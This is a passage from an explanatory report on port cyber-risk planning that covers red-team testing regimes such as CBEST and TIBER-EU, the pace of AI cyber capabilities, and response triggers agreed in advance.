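Robust decision making has less of a track record here. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) applied it, as a proof of concept, to the mix of air-launched munitions the US should buy. *Prescriptive Analytics-based Robust Decision-making Model for Cyber Disaster Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes it for cyber disasters but identifies obtaining reliable inputs as the difficulty. None of this work compares losses between organisations that used these rules and those that did not.

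### Testing the plan on live systems

Whichever rule the port uses, its table may be wrong, and a simulated attack can reveal some of the errors. British regulators have used a simulated-attack scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. Threat intelligence specialists choose attackers and scenarios that would be plausible and severe for a bank's most important services. A red team, hired to act as the attacker, then carries out these scenarios on the bank's live systems.

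The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests of banks and other financial firms. Testers found unpatched computers, passwords in spreadsheets, poorly tuned alarms, networks without enough internal barriers, and helpdesks that did little to check callers' identities. They recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The firms had rated their own threat intelligence above target in every area. Although that rating measures something different from the tests, the contrast is a reason not to rely on self-assessment. The regulators advise firms to base their repair plans after a test on how much risk each repair removes, and then to check that the repairs work.

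The euro area's central banks have a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) describes changes made to match the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law. Purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together to learn from the test, is now compulsory. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* notes that firms covered by the law's testing rules must hold a test at least every three years.

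A red-team test could disprove "few flaws" but not confirm it, because testers try only some routes for a limited time. If testers got from the booking website to the crane controls, the port would also have reason to take the cascade column more seriously. Testing a single firm reveals little about failures that spread between organisations. A national exercise that included the railway, the power company and the army could check whether the port's manual fallback would work if all of them needed the same engineers.

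Three years is a long time between tests. If AI's cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, the slower of AISI's earlier estimates, they would double four times before the next test.

### Triggers agreed in advance

The port can prepare for changes between tests by agreeing what would make it act. Sriver and colleagues cite planning for the Thames Barrier, London's flood defence, as a case where simple thresholds marked out the futures that mattered to the decision. The port already has two such thresholds, at a 76% and a 47% chance of few flaws. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the port needs signals that it can observe, such as these invented ones:

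| Signal | Agreed response |
| --- | --- |
| A public test shows that an AI model can take over a hardened network with active defenders | Disconnect the crane maker's remote link and order the equipment for segmentation |
| A red team reaches the crane controls from the office network | Release money already set aside for segmentation |
| The backlog grows for three months in a row | Bring in contractors under an existing agreement |

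A trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. Suppose segmentation takes 12 months to install, and the port mainly fears attackers who use models that anyone can download. If those models reach a given capability eight months after the best commercial ones, a port that waits until a downloadable model passes the test will be exposed for a year. If it acts when a commercial model passes, it will be exposed for four months, and can keep the remote link disconnected during that time.

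Capability tests are imperfect signals because a developer may keep its strongest model private, and a test may leave out defences that a real attacker would face. The port should therefore not treat the absence of a signal as proof of safety, and it should set different thresholds for different responses. Weak evidence is enough to justify disconnecting a remote link, which is cheap and easy to reverse. Rebuilding the network is expensive and hard to reverse, so the port should ask for stronger evidence, such as a second test or a successful attack on a similar port. The terminal company and the port authority should agree in advance who pays and who has the authority to act, so that a dispute does not delay the response.
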